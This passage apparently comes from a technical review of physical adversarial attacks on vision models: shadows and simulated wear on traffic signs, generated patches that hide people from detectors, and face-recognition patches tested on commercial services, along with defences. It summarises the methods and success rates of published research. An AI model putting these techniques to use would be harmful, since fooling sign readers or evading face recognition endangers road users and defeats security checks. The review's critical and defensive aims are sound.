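The program searches for only six numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of the triangle's three corners. Zhong and colleagues first tried to estimate gradients from the model's outputs, but the estimates either vanished or became enormous. They suspect this happened because the corners sit on whole pixels and each pixel is either in the shadow or out of it.

Suppose a program shifts a corner of the shadow by a hundredth of a pixel to estimate the gradient. Usually no pixel enters or leaves the shadow, so the image stays the same and the estimated gradient is zero. Occasionally one pixel crosses the border, and the model's confidence changes by, say, 0.01. Dividing 0.01 by a hundredth of a pixel gives a gradient of 1, which wrongly implies that moving the corner by one pixel would change the confidence from 0 to 1.

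They switched to particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by the way flocks of birds look for food. Each "particle" is one candidate triangle, with a position *x* (its six numbers) and a velocity *v*. The usual version of the method updates both in every round:

$$v \leftarrow wv + c_1 r_1 (b_{own} - x) + c_2 r_2 (b_{swarm} - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

*b<sub>own</sub>* is the best triangle this particle has found so far, and *b<sub>swarm</sub>* is the best any particle has found. The best triangle is the one that leaves the model least confident in the true sign. The weights *w*, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are fixed, while *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are random numbers that keep the particles from all taking the same path. The search ends when the model misclassifies the sign or after a set number of rounds. If it fails, the program starts again with new triangles,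 up to five runs in total.

### Results in image files

Zhong and colleagues attacked the two classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues had used for their sticker attack. LISA-CNN recognises 16 common American signs, and GTSRB-CNN recognises 43 German ones. Zhong and colleagues left out images in which the sign was already dark. The table shows the results by shadow strength, with a lower *k* meaning a darker shadow. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

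| *k* | American signs, success (%) | American signs, queries | German signs, success (%) | German signs, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100.00 | 27 | 97.37 | 98 |
| 0.43 | 98.23 | 91 | 90.47 | 127 |
| 0.55 | 93.18 | 169 | 84.25 | 188 |
| 0.70 | 72.71 | 293 | 66.73 | 343 |

A faint shadow that removed only 30% of the lightness fooled the classifiers on about 70% of the signs. Using a nine-sided shadow instead of a triangle raised the success rate from 97.95% to 99.59% on the American signs and from 90.80% to 97.59% on the German ones. Zhong and colleagues kept the triangle because a shadow with many sides looks less natural and is harder to cast.

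They do not report how often a randomly placed triangle fools the models, so their results don't show how often the shadow of a tree or lamp post would cause the same error by accident.

The choice of classifiers may also make the attack look stronger than it is. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) compared these two designs and a third specialised one with five general-purpose networks. It used computed marks instead of shadows and found the specialised designs easier to fool. The training data mattered too. In a test with printed stop signs and faint marks, the LISA-CNN design gave the attacker's chosen answer in 100% of frames after training on American signs, but in only 1.71% after training on German ones.

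Weak classifiers only partly explain the shadow attack's success, however. Irshad and colleagues tested the attack on eight general-purpose networks, including three transformers, and it succeeded on 53% to 94% of images, depending on the network and the collection of signs. The networks were trained on only 2,199 images for one collection and 1,504 for the other, which may have made them easier to fool.

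### Casting the shadow on a real sign

Before the physical attack, Zhong and colleagues cast a test shadow on the sign to measure *k*. Their program then used EOT, averaging the model's confidence over the original image and ten copies altered in sharpness, brightness, perspective, motion blur and shadow strength.

The attack has a second stage because a car could combine votes from many frames, and scattered errors might then cancel out. Once the search had found any wrong answer, the program ran again to make the model as confident as possible in that answer.

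The outdoor video, 220 frames long, was filmed with a camera moving towards a sign shaded by cardboard. The indoor videos, each 100 frames long, were filmed while walking up a dark stairwell towards signs lit by a torch.

| Setting | True sign | Frames misread (%) | Commonest wrong answer | Frames with that answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | Speed limit 25 | 100 | Speed limit 35 | 95.91 |
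| Stairwell | Speed limit 25 | 100 | Speed limit 35 | 88 |
| Stairwell | Speed limit 30 | 100 | Speed limit 35 | 93 |
| Stairwell | Speed limit 35 | 95 | Speed limit 30 | 71 |
| Stairwell | Speed limit 45 | 100 | Signal ahead | 76 |

Success in every frame is much stronger evidence than a high average success rate, because a car that remembers signs needs only a few correct frames to read one. But in the outdoor video a person drew the box around the sign in every frame, so the test did not measure whether a detector would have placed it as accurately. Zhong and colleagues also did not test a commercial sign reader.

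### What a shadow cannot do

An attacker cannot easily use a shadow to force a wrong answer of their choice. A shadow can darken part of a sign but can't brighten it or add colour, and the attacker controls only six numbers. The second stage of the search makes a wrong answer steady, but which answer that is depends on the model. In four of the five videos, the wrong answer was a speed limit within 10 miles per hour of the true one, which is less dangerous than a missed stop sign.

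The attack also needs one strong light. Shadows are faint under a cloudy sky or several street lamps, so *k* is high and the success rate drops.

Shadows cast by sunlight also move, which makes the attack harder to sustain. Zhong and colleagues used this movement to design a "scheduled" attack, in which a fixed piece of cardboard fools the model only at a certain time of day. They simulated it on eight German speed limit signs but did not test it physically. In one case the model classified a 30 sign as 80 for about two minutes and as 20 for the next 45 seconds, then classified it correctly again. The attacks lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes.

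### Defences against shadows

The simplest defence is to add random shadows to the training images. Searching for the worst shadow for each image would be more thorough, but Zhong and colleagues considered it too slow. On American signs at *k* = 0.43, training with random shadows raised the share of images that resisted the attack from 1.73% to 40.93%, and the average number of queries per successful attack from 91 to 850. Accuracy on clean signs hardly changed.

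Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, got better results by giving the classifier a fourth channel in addition to red, green and blue. In one version, this channel is a threshold map, which marks a pixel white if it is brighter than the weighted average of its immediate neighbourhood and black otherwise. A shadow darkens a pixel and its neighbours in roughly the same proportion, so the comparison usually comes out the same except at the shadow's border. For example, a pixel of 70 in a neighbourhood averaging 60 becomes 30 in a neighbourhood averaging 26, and is still marked white.

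In the other version, the channel is an edge map, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Both versions also train on images with random shadows. The table gives the percentage of German signs on which the attack failed.

| Defence | *k* = 0.20 | *k* = 0.43 | *k* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 | 9.53 | 33.27 |
| Random shadows in training | 15.89 | 28.38 | 55.30 |
| Threshold map | 73.82 | 76.63 | 78.57 |
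| Edge map | 75.41 | 78.02 | 85.46 |

The extra channel lowered accuracy on clean signs by about one percentage point. The swarm search never uses gradients, so this improvement cannot come from making gradients useless to the attacker, which is the only way some defences work.

Wang and colleagues also report that their defence makes the attacker use more queries. The baseline in their table is labelled as Zhong and colleagues' retrained model, but its numbers match those for the undefended model. The retrained model required about 465 queries at *k* = 0.43, almost the same as the 456 required with edge maps. The attack still succeeds on more than a fifth of signs at that strength, and Wang and colleagues call their defence insufficient for critical tasks such as sign recognition.

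### Simulated wear and damage

Unlike shadows, rust and peeling paint stay on a sign until someone repairs it. Irshad and colleagues trained an image generator on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The generator takes a picture of a clean sign and a "damage code", a list of numbers that describes a style of wear, and adds cracks, fading, rust or dirt to the sign.

The attack searches for a damage code that makes the classifier err. It starts with a random code, tries 30 variations, and keeps the one that leaves the classifier least confident in the right answer. If none causes an error, the attack widens the range of variation and tries again, for up to 15 rounds, or about 450 queries. Wider variation makes success more likely but changes the sign's appearance more.

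The next table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the eight networks. The larger collection has 14 kinds of sign and the smaller one has 10. The first row shows how often the networks made mistakes without an attack. (For the larger collection, the paper prints an average of 15.23, but its eight individual figures average 9.6.)

| Attack | Larger collection | Smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
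| None | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Laser beam | 70.1 | 59.7 |
| Shadow | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| Reflected light | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| Simulated wear | 91.4 | 93.3 |

Simulated wear also transferred better between networks than shadows did. On the larger collection, simulated-wear images made to fool one network fooled the other seven 45% to 64% of the time on average, compared with 30% to 38% for shadows. On the smaller collection, the rates were 28% to 41% for wear and 18% to 26% for shadows.

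Ordinary damage is far less harmful than these rates suggest. Irshad and colleagues tested a classifier on photographs of real damaged signs, and it identified 90.1% correctly. The real damage may have been milder than the simulated kind, but the gap suggests that most of the attack's success comes from the search.

It is unclear how an attacker could use the method, because nobody can make rust grow in a computed pattern. For the physical test, the researchers printed pictures of damaged "50" signs instead of damaging real ones. They photographed the prints indoors and outdoors from several distances and angles. They show examples that the classifier misread but give no success rate.

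Adding the simulated damage to the training images raised accuracy on real damaged signs from 90.1% to 95.4%, compared with 93.4% for standard distortions such as blur and fog. This training only partly defended against the attack itself. One network's accuracy on attacked images rose from 4.6% to 50.7% on the larger collection and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the smaller one.

### Patches along the edge of a sign

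In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) altered only a thin ring around the sign's edge, leaving the number or symbol uncovered. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and the ring covers less than a tenth of the pixels on average. In this white-box attack, a generator network learns to fill the ring with colours that lower the classifier's score for the true sign.

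Other parts of the loss penalise colours and textures that stand out from the surrounding surface. The program works on colour first, since matching the texture achieves little while the colour is obviously wrong. It multiplies the main texture penalties by

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(12 - \Delta E)}}$$

where Δ*E* is the distance in LAB between the average colour of the patch and that of its surroundings. At a distance of 13, *g* is about 0.02 and these penalties hardly count. At 11 it is about 0.98, and they apply almost in full.

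Ji and colleagues attacked four classifiers trained on Chinese signs, using 265 images that all four had classified correctly. The digital figures below are the highest success rates reached during 100 rounds of training, so they are somewhat optimistic. For the physical test, they printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, head-on and at 15 degrees to either side. All the printed patches were made against GTSRB-CNN, so the physical results for the other three classifiers show how well the patches transfer.

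| Classifier | Digital test (%) | Printed signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 84.09 | 78.3 |
| MobileNetV3 | 91.95 | 43.3 |
| ResNet18 | 89.23 | 46.7 |
| ResNet50 | 80.08 | 51.7 |

All four classifiers classified the unaltered prints correctly. However, the researchers had chosen the patches that transferred best in the digital test, and the attack weakened as the camera moved away. The prints were small, so the short test distances correspond to longer ones for real signs. For example, a print 20 cm wide at 1.5 metres looks as large as a sign 60 cm wide at 4.5 metres. A car would still need to recognise the sign from much further away.

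The ring leaves the symbol visible, so the attack does not work by hiding what a driver would read. But Ji and colleagues did not test a plain ring of the same width, so they can't separate the effect of the computed colours from the effect of covering the border.

### Leaves and snow

Leaves and snow need no computed colours, so the attacker only has to choose where they go. Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five American signs. Their program tried a grid of positions, eight angles and sizes from a tenth to half of the sign's area. LISA-CNN misclassified the sign in 10 of the 15 combinations of leaf and sign. No leaf caused an error on the yield sign, and only the maple leaf caused one on the stop sign.

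Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, repeated the experiment with nine AI-generated pictures of snowballs. LISA-CNN misread the sign in 43 of 45 combinations. Both experiments were entirely digital and used one photograph of each sign and one small classifier.

The errors suggest that what a patch depicts hardly matters on some signs. LISA-CNN labelled the merge sign "pedestrian crossing" with more than 96% confidence for all three leaves and all nine snowballs. Plain black and white rectangles had produced the same error in Etim and Szefer's sticker experiment. A leaf-like object may give the attacker an excuse, but on the merge sign it seems to fool the classifier by covering the right spot.

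## Generated pictures used as patches

The leaves and snowballs were ready-made pictures, so the attacker could choose only their size, angle and position. An image generator can also alter the picture itself while keeping it recognisable as a dog, a flower or a cat. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) used a generator to design dog pictures that hide a person from a detector when worn on a T-shirt.

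### Searching over a generator's input

Hu and colleagues mainly used BigGAN, the image generator that Casper and colleagues also used for their patches. Like Sharif and colleagues' generator of eyeglass frames, BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained in competition with a second network. It turns a list of 120 numbers, *z*, and a category, such as "dog", into a picture 128 pixels square. The picture has 49,152 colour values, but the attacker adjusts only the 120 numbers, each of which affects many pixels at once.

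The program starts with random inputs, generates a dog and pastes it onto the people in a batch of photographs. For each photograph, the loss is the detector's highest product of objectness and "person" score, and a small penalty discourages speckle. Gradient descent works backwards from the loss to the patch's pixels, as it does for a noise patch, and then through the generator to the 120 inputs. After each step, the program clips every input to a fixed range:

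$$z_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(z_i, -\tau),\, \tau\big)$$

BigGAN was trained on inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, nearly all of which lie between −3 and 3. Inputs far outside that range tend to produce unrealistic pictures. A lower *τ* therefore helps keep the dog realistic but leaves fewer pictures to choose from. Hu and colleagues usually set *τ* to 50, a very loose limit.

### Diffusion models

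A GAN produces a picture in one pass, while a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, often guided by a text prompt. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, used Stable Diffusion, a public model of this kind. They first generated an ordinary picture, *x*<sub>0</sub>, which the model stores in compressed form. At every step of the attack, their program mixed it with fresh noise *ε*:

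$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \varepsilon$$

The weight *ᾱ<sub>t</sub>* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises from 0 to 1,000, so a higher *t* means more noise. The program set *t* to 500, had the model remove the noise in three steps, and pasted the result onto the photographs. It then adjusted *x*<sub>0</sub> to lower the detector's score. The noise produces new variations to try, and the prompt keeps each one recognisable. Lin and colleagues found that the pictures varied too little when *t* was below about 300, and that above about 700 the model drew attractive pictures regardless of the attack.

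In *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on about 5,000 cat photographs. Their program adjusted the mean and spread of the model's starting noise, with a penalty for moving away from the standard bell curve.

### Noise and generated pictures on the same detectors

All three groups tested their patches on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and counted each detector's results on clean photographs as 100%. The table gives mAP in per cent, and lower figures mean stronger attacks. Thys and colleagues made the noise patch on YOLOv2, whereas the generated pictures were made separately for each detector. "Tiny" detectors are smaller, faster versions.

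| Detector | White square | Noise patch | GAN dog | Lin and colleagues' diffusion picture | Chen and colleagues' diffusion cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 69.63 | 2.13 | 12.06 | 11.62 | 11.73 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.93 | 22.51 | 34.93 | 28.53 | 31.96 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 66.45 | 8.74 | 10.02 | 8.31 | 13.76 |
| YOLOv4 | 72.48 | 12.89 | 22.63 | 14.47 | 19.34 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 59.66 | 3.25 | 8.67 | 8.45 | 15.48 |
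| Faster R-CNN | 65.40 | 39.41 | 42.47 | 37.81 | Not tested |

(Chen and colleagues give 26.34 for YOLOv4 in a second table.)

Only the YOLOv2 row compares white-box attacks of both kinds, and in that row the noise patch was about ten points stronger. In the other rows, the noise patch was transferred from YOLOv2, but it still beat every GAN dog, including those made for the detector being tested. When Hu and colleagues transferred their own YOLOv2 dog to the same five detectors, mAP was between 24.89 and 52.54.

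Lin and colleagues' diffusion pictures beat the GAN dogs in every row, while Chen and colleagues' cats were weaker than the dogs on both tiny detectors. But the diffusion pictures did not transfer better than the dogs. When both were made on YOLOv4-tiny, mAP averaged over nine detectors was 36.99 for a GAN dog and 38.35 for a diffusion picture, where a lower mAP means a stronger attack. The noise patch averaged 19.86. Even a diffusion picture optimised on all nine detectors together lowered mAP only to 32.35.

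Lin and colleagues also pasted in a generated picture that they had not optimised, which reduced average mAP to 66.21. Covering people's clothes with a picture therefore lowered mAP by about 34 points on average, half the 68-point drop caused by the picture optimised on all nine detectors. Optimisation made more difference when a patch was tested on the detector it was made for. On YOLOv2, mAP was 62.74 with the unoptimised picture and 11.62 with the one optimised for that detector.

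The subject of the picture and the starting point of the optimisation also affect the result. On YOLOv4-tiny, Hu and colleagues' peacock patch left mAP at 25.16 and their anime faces left it at 34 to 40, compared with 8.67 for the dog. Their *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports an average of 14.95 over three starting points, with a standard deviation of 4.44. Differences of a few points between generators may therefore be due to a lucky starting point.

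Placing patches differently can almost completely hide the effect of optimisation. Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, put one patch in a fixed place in each photograph instead of one on each person. YOLOv3's mAP was 43.8% on clean photographs, 4.2% with a plain black square, 3.4% with a noise patch and 3.8% to 4.4% with generated pictures. The patches differed much more in average precision for people alone: 80.3% on clean photographs, 55.2% with the black square, 28.4% with the noise patch and 32.0% to 46.0% with generated pictures. However, the test used only 45 photographs.

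One of their daisies turned completely black during optimisation. Varying the patch's brightness and contrast at each step prevented this.

### Preparing a generated picture for the camera

Expectation over transformation worked poorly with BigGAN. Hu and colleagues tested dog patches on YOLOv4-tiny under simulated rotation, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering. Including these changes in the optimisation lowered the mAP only from 63.37 to 60.44. They suspect that the generator's range of pictures is too limited to include one that works under all the changes.

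Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023), in *AdvART*, did without a generator for this reason. Their program changes pixels directly, and a penalty keeps the patch close to a chosen artwork. They trained with rotation, scaling, noise and changes of light, and got an mAP of 15.82 on YOLOv3, 17.7 on YOLOv4 and 8.81 on YOLOv4-tiny. On YOLOv2, their 20.8 was weaker than the GAN dog's 12.06. (Their four results for a YOLOv3-tiny patch match figures in Hu and colleagues' results for a YOLOv3 patch, in a different order, which suggests a copying error.)

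In a physical test on YOLOv4-tiny, Hu and colleagues printed a generated picture of a dog, 40 by 30 cm, on a T-shirt and filmed the wearer from about two metres, next to someone in an ordinary shirt. The detector always found the person in the ordinary shirt, but it found the person in the dog shirt in only 24% to 38% of cases indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors. In another outdoor test, reported in the supplement, it found the wearer 50.5% of the time from the front and 82.4% of the time when the wearer turned. Neither test included a T-shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog.

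Lin and colleagues repeated the T-shirt test with a picture generated by a diffusion model and reported an mAP of about 23% both indoors and outdoors. Guesmi and colleagues photographed one person and reported that their artwork hid the wearer 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the GAN-generated picture.

Chen and colleagues printed their generated cat picture on cardboard and reported a 75% success rate against YOLOv3 indoors, at two to three metres. YOLOv3 labelled the patch a cat. Similarly, YOLOv2 had labelled a noise patch by Thys and colleagues a teddy bear.

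### Searching with queries

Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, searched BigGAN's inputs without the detector's weights, using only its answers and confidence scores. In each round, their program makes *n* variations of the current input by adding random lists of numbers *ε<sub>i</sub>*, scaled by *σ*. It measures the loss *L<sub>i</sub>* of each resulting picture and estimates the gradient:

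$$g = \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

If variations with a higher first number tend to have a higher loss, the first entry of *g* is positive, and the program lowers the first number. A second classifier, which the attacker owns, helps keep the picture recognisable.

The search tried up to 110 variations in each of 1,000 rounds, which Lapid and colleagues count as 110,000 queries. The number of submitted images could be higher, because the method averages each variation's loss over several photographs. Placing a cartoon sticker took only several hundred queries. However, that search had to be repeated for each face, while one generated picture works on many people.

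The next table gives average precision for detecting people, in per cent. The two query columns show the best result from several settings. Both searches estimate gradients in a similar way.

| Detector | No patch | Noise, white-box | GAN picture, white-box | Pixels, by queries | GAN picture, by queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 100.0 | 8.4 | 16.9 | 77.7 | 23.2 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 93.0 | 11.3 | 14.5 | 77.9 | 16.3 |
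| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 25.6 | 36.1 | 71.8 | 28.6 |
| SSD-L | 72.4 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 67.2 | 37.2 |
| L-DETR | 95.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 57.3 |

When an attacker could only query the detector, searching over a generator's 120 inputs worked far better than searching over pixels. The strongest pixel method tested, which changes small squares at random, left YOLOv3-tiny at 41.6%. A generator can therefore strengthen a black-box attack by making the search manageable, even though it weakens most white-box attacks.

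In Lapid and colleagues' table, their method beat only one of the two white-box attacks on each of YOLOv5s and SSD-L, although they say it beat both. It did beat both on L-DETR, a transformer, but the white-box patches hardly did better than the pixel search there, so they were probably poorly tuned for that detector. All of these tests were digital.

### Flower patches

TnT, short for "universal naturalistic adversarial patches", is a 2021 attack by Doan and colleagues that uses pictures of flowers as patches to make classifiers err. According to Pavlitskaya and colleagues, the attack takes a GAN trained on flower photographs and searches its possible outputs for one picture that works on many different images. They report that its success rate was up to three times that of LaVAN, a method for computing noise patches.

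"Up to" refers to the most favourable comparison, so the typical advantage may be much smaller. Still, a recognisable picture outperformed a noise patch in this case, though on classifiers rather than detectors.

### Face patches that transfer

A generator can also make patches transfer better between models, if its pictures suit the task. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who cannot query the target system and must make the patch on a substitute model.

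They argue that a search over pixels overfits the substitute model. Many pixel patterns can make ArcFace match two different people, and some of them exploit quirks that other models don't share. The search doesn't avoid these patterns, because they work on ArcFace.

Two experiments support the argument. In the first, Xiao and colleagues started the search from the target person's face instead of the attacker's, and the patches transferred much better. The original search also allowed these better patches, but it produced others. In the second, they varied how far each pixel could change. Transfer improved until the limit was around 40 brightness levels out of 255, then got worse. A higher limit still allows every patch that a lower one does, so the search must have been using the extra freedom to fit the substitute model more closely.

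Xiao and colleagues filled the patch with the output of StyleGAN2, a generator trained on photographs of faces. Their program adjusts the generator's inputs, which changes features such as the eyes and eyebrows, and pastes the result into an area shaped like spectacle frames. They expected different models to respond similarly to such features because the models had all learned to recognise faces.

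The table gives the percentage of digital impersonations that succeeded on 400 pairs of high-quality photographs. Apart from the simple paste, the program optimised every patch on ArcFace, where at least 98% succeeded. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services.

| Content of the patch | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own features, pasted in | 37.00 | 30.00 | 24.25 | 9.00 |
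| Pixels, starting from attacker's face | 36.75 | 27.25 | 19.00 | 6.50 |
| Pixels, starting from target's face | 49.75 | 34.25 | 25.25 | 7.50 |
| Output of face generator | 58.25 | 46.25 | 34.25 | 17.00 |
| Output of car generator | 9.50 | 10.75 | Not tested | Not tested |

On these four systems, pasting in the target's features worked at least as well as optimising pixels starting from the attacker's face. The face generator did better than both, so copying the target's features does not fully explain its success.

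For dodging, the generator raised success from 29.75% to 61.00% on CosFace, from 70.50% to 93.75% on FaceNet and from 16.25% to 79.75% on Face++. But the advantage depended on the substitute model. When Xiao and colleagues made impersonation patches on FaceNet, the best pixel method outperformed the generator, succeeding on 30.00% of pairs for ArcFace and 33.00% for CosFace, compared with 27.50% and 24.50%.

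The car generator is the most informative control. Its patches fooled ArcFace almost every time but rarely fooled other models, so restricting a patch to realistic pictures is not enough to make it transfer. The pictures need features that the target model also uses. This may explain why the dog patches transferred poorly between person detectors.

The generator also needs to be able to produce a wide enough range of pictures. Patches from ProGAN, an older generator trained on faces, fooled ArcFace itself on only 67.5% of pairs. Patches from StyleGAN2 fooled it on only 41.75% when the program could adjust the generator's basic input but not the separate inputs to its layers.

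In a small physical test, one volunteer wore printed glasses to impersonate each of three people, and the team compared 100 video frames per target. The generated patches produced a higher average similarity to the target than the best pixel method in five of six comparisons, with gains from 0.012 to 0.285. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many frames would have counted as a match.

### Software that looks for noise

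Some defences search an image for a patch and remove it before the main model sees it. Among those that Kumar and Agarwal (2026) list in *The Unseen Adversaries* is a 2023 method that looks for areas of unusual entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of pixels in a small window that have brightness *i*. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0, and one with 64 equally common brightness levels has an entropy of 6. A noise patch can stand out from a plain shirt or wall by this measure. A generated picture of a dog should be harder to find, because its entropy is closer to that of an ordinary photograph.

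Segment and Complete (SAC) instead outlines the patch using a network trained on examples of noise patches. Lin and colleagues tested it with YOLOv2. The figures are mAP in per cent, so a successful defence would raise them.

| Patch | Without SAC | With SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2.68 | 24.53 |
| GAN dog | 12.06 | 16.32 |
| Diffusion picture | 11.62 | 11.62 |

The SAC defence had no effect on the attack that used the diffusion-generated picture, but it made the noise patch the weakest attack instead of the strongest. Even against the noise patch, it recovered less than a quarter of the detector's accuracy.

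### Defences that do not depend on appearance

Other defences look for a patch's effect on the model. *SentiNet* (2018) finds the region that most influenced a classifier's answer and pastes it into other photographs. If the classifier then gives the same answer for those photographs, the region is probably a patch. In principle this works as well for a patch that looks like a flower as for one that looks like noise. It should work less well for a cartoon sticker that fools the model only in one position on one face.

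*SpaNN* (2025) also uses the model's response. It marks the strongest activations inside the network at a series of thresholds and looks for suspicious clusters, so it can search for several patches at once.

A third approach limits the damage without having to recognise the patch. PatchCleanser, which Kumar and Agarwal also list, covers one part of the image at a time with a blank mask and compares the classifier's answers. If the mask is large enough, at least one position hides the whole patch, and a second round of masking helps decide which answer to trust. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small area of the image. A small patch can then corrupt only a few features, and the defence masks any features that give suspiciously strong evidence for one answer.

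Both methods can guarantee a correct answer on some images, whatever the patch looks like. But the guarantee holds only up to a maximum patch size, so it would not cover a shadow across half a road sign or stripes painted over a whole face.

### Detectors trained to find patches

NAPGuard is a detector for natural-looking patches. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested it on patches from a new attack made against YOLOv2. NAPGuard's average precision was 99.46% on INRIA, the collection it had been trained on, but only 42.92% to 58.15% on four others. It often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch, especially when the objects were small. PAD, a defence that finds patches and blacks them out, sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. The test shows that NAPGuard performs worse on unfamiliar photographs, but it did not compare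 natural patches with noise patches, so it does not show which kind NAPGuard finds more easily.

Kumar and Agarwal tested simpler detectors on ten patches that earlier researchers had optimised against three classifiers. In each detector, a standard network extracted features from the photograph, and a conventional classifier used them to decide whether a patch was present. When the same patch appeared in both the training and the test photographs, the best combinations were about 99% accurate. VGG16's features worked best on these familiar patches, but a transformer's features worked better than VGG16's on patches missing from the training data. A detector that scores best on known patches may therefore be worse than another at finding new ones.

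## What happened when commercial systems were tested

Researchers describe three different kinds of test as "real-world". In some, people wear or hold a patch in front of a camera, and a research model processes the pictures. In others, researchers send edited image files to a commercial service. In the most demanding, they put a physical object in front of a complete product, such as a car or an access-control camera.

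Success in one kind of test may not carry over to another. Wei and colleagues filmed nine people wearing cartoon stickers, and three research models gave the wrong name in 82% to 98% of frames. They also tried the stickers on a commercial service, but only by pasting them into photographs, and the success rate never exceeded 47%. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports trials in which a person wore a printed patch, but the target was ArcFace, a research model. Physical trials on research models show that a patch still works when seen through a camera, but they don't test whatever a company adds around its model, such as image compression, a check for a live person or a memory of earlier frames.

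### Face++ and the coloured glasses

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues tested their eyeglass frames on Face++, a commercial service that trains a face-recognition model on photographs its customers supply. They uploaded photographs of the ten people their smaller research model could recognise. For each new picture, Face++ returned the three most likely names with confidence scores, but it gave no information about its model.

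The team first tried dodging with glasses in random colours, which "worked immediately for several images", but they gave no count. They then tried impersonation, which is harder, using a program that adjusted the colours based only on the names and scores that Face++ returned. They ran this search three times for each of four pairs of people, and all twelve runs succeeded.

| Person in the photograph | Target | Average queries |
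|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen | Bauer | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Bhagavatula | 134 |
| A volunteer | Sharif | 25 |
| The same volunteer | Clive Owen | 59 |

For two of the pairs, the team deliberately picked a target who was not among the top three names for the original photograph. Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so its limit would not have hindered an attacker.

Sharif was the easiest target, possibly because Face++ had learned to associate glasses with him, as the team suspected its own model had. Each search started with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses, and searches for this target took 25 queries on average, so one of the random pairs was probably enough without optimisation.

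The test left out the physical part of the attack. The program pasted the glasses into image files, and nobody wore them in front of a camera. Face++ also matched faces against only ten people.

When Xiao and colleagues later tested Face++, their generated patches succeeded in 34.25% of impersonation attempts, a much lower figure. But they made the patches without querying the service, and they used it to compare pairs of faces, so the two results don't show whether Face++ had become harder to fool.

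### Cartoon stickers on a commercial service

Wei and colleagues gave the commercial service they tested a task closer to ordinary use: finding each face in a database of 5,749 or 8,192 people, drawn respectively from the public collections Labeled Faces in the Wild and CelebA. The table compares the service with FaceNet on the same task. The figures are success rates in per cent, and each range covers three stickers.

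| Attack | Collection | FaceNet | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 43.11–48.82 | 39.05–42.81 |
| Dodging | CelebA | 66.44–80.03 | 43.95–46.17 |
| Impersonation | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 41.63–46.85 | 34.65–35.93 |
| Impersonation | CelebA | 55.15–58.82 | 37.96–40.25 |

A successful attack on the service took about 470 to 590 queries on average. Wei and colleagues describe the results against the service as only slightly lower than those against FaceNet, and attribute the difference to defences such as image compression. "Slightly" fits the first collection, where the gap in dodging was 1 to 8 percentage points, but on CelebA the gap was 22 to 35 points. Compression alone does not obviously explain why the service did so much better on CelebA.

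These results come from digital tests in which the attacker could submit hundreds of versions of the same photograph and read the score each time. Someone at a locked door usually can't see the scores or make that many attempts.

### A phone screen in front of a commercial camera

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested an unnamed commercial face-recognition camera as a complete product. Volunteers held a phone displaying a computed pattern near their mouths. The attack resembles the printed eyeglass frames because it puts a computed pattern, rather than an ordinary picture, on an ordinary object.

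The team made the patterns on three research models (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace) and relied on them transferring to the camera, which provided no gradients and allowed few queries. They made five patterns for each of five volunteers and tried each pattern five times, for a total of 125 attempts per method. The best version dodged recognition in 56% of attempts. Three older methods, also displayed on the phone, succeeded in 24% to 28%.

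Leonenkova and colleagues' attack succeeded in 56% of attempts with a total-variation penalty on speckle and in 48% without it. They nevertheless argue that showing the pattern on a screen makes the penalty unnecessary, since nobody has to print the pattern. The penalised version also did slightly better on Face++, lowering the similarity between the clean and altered faces to 0.755, compared with 0.777 for the other version. They don't say what similarity Face++ requires for a match, so these scores don't show whether the service would have been fooled.

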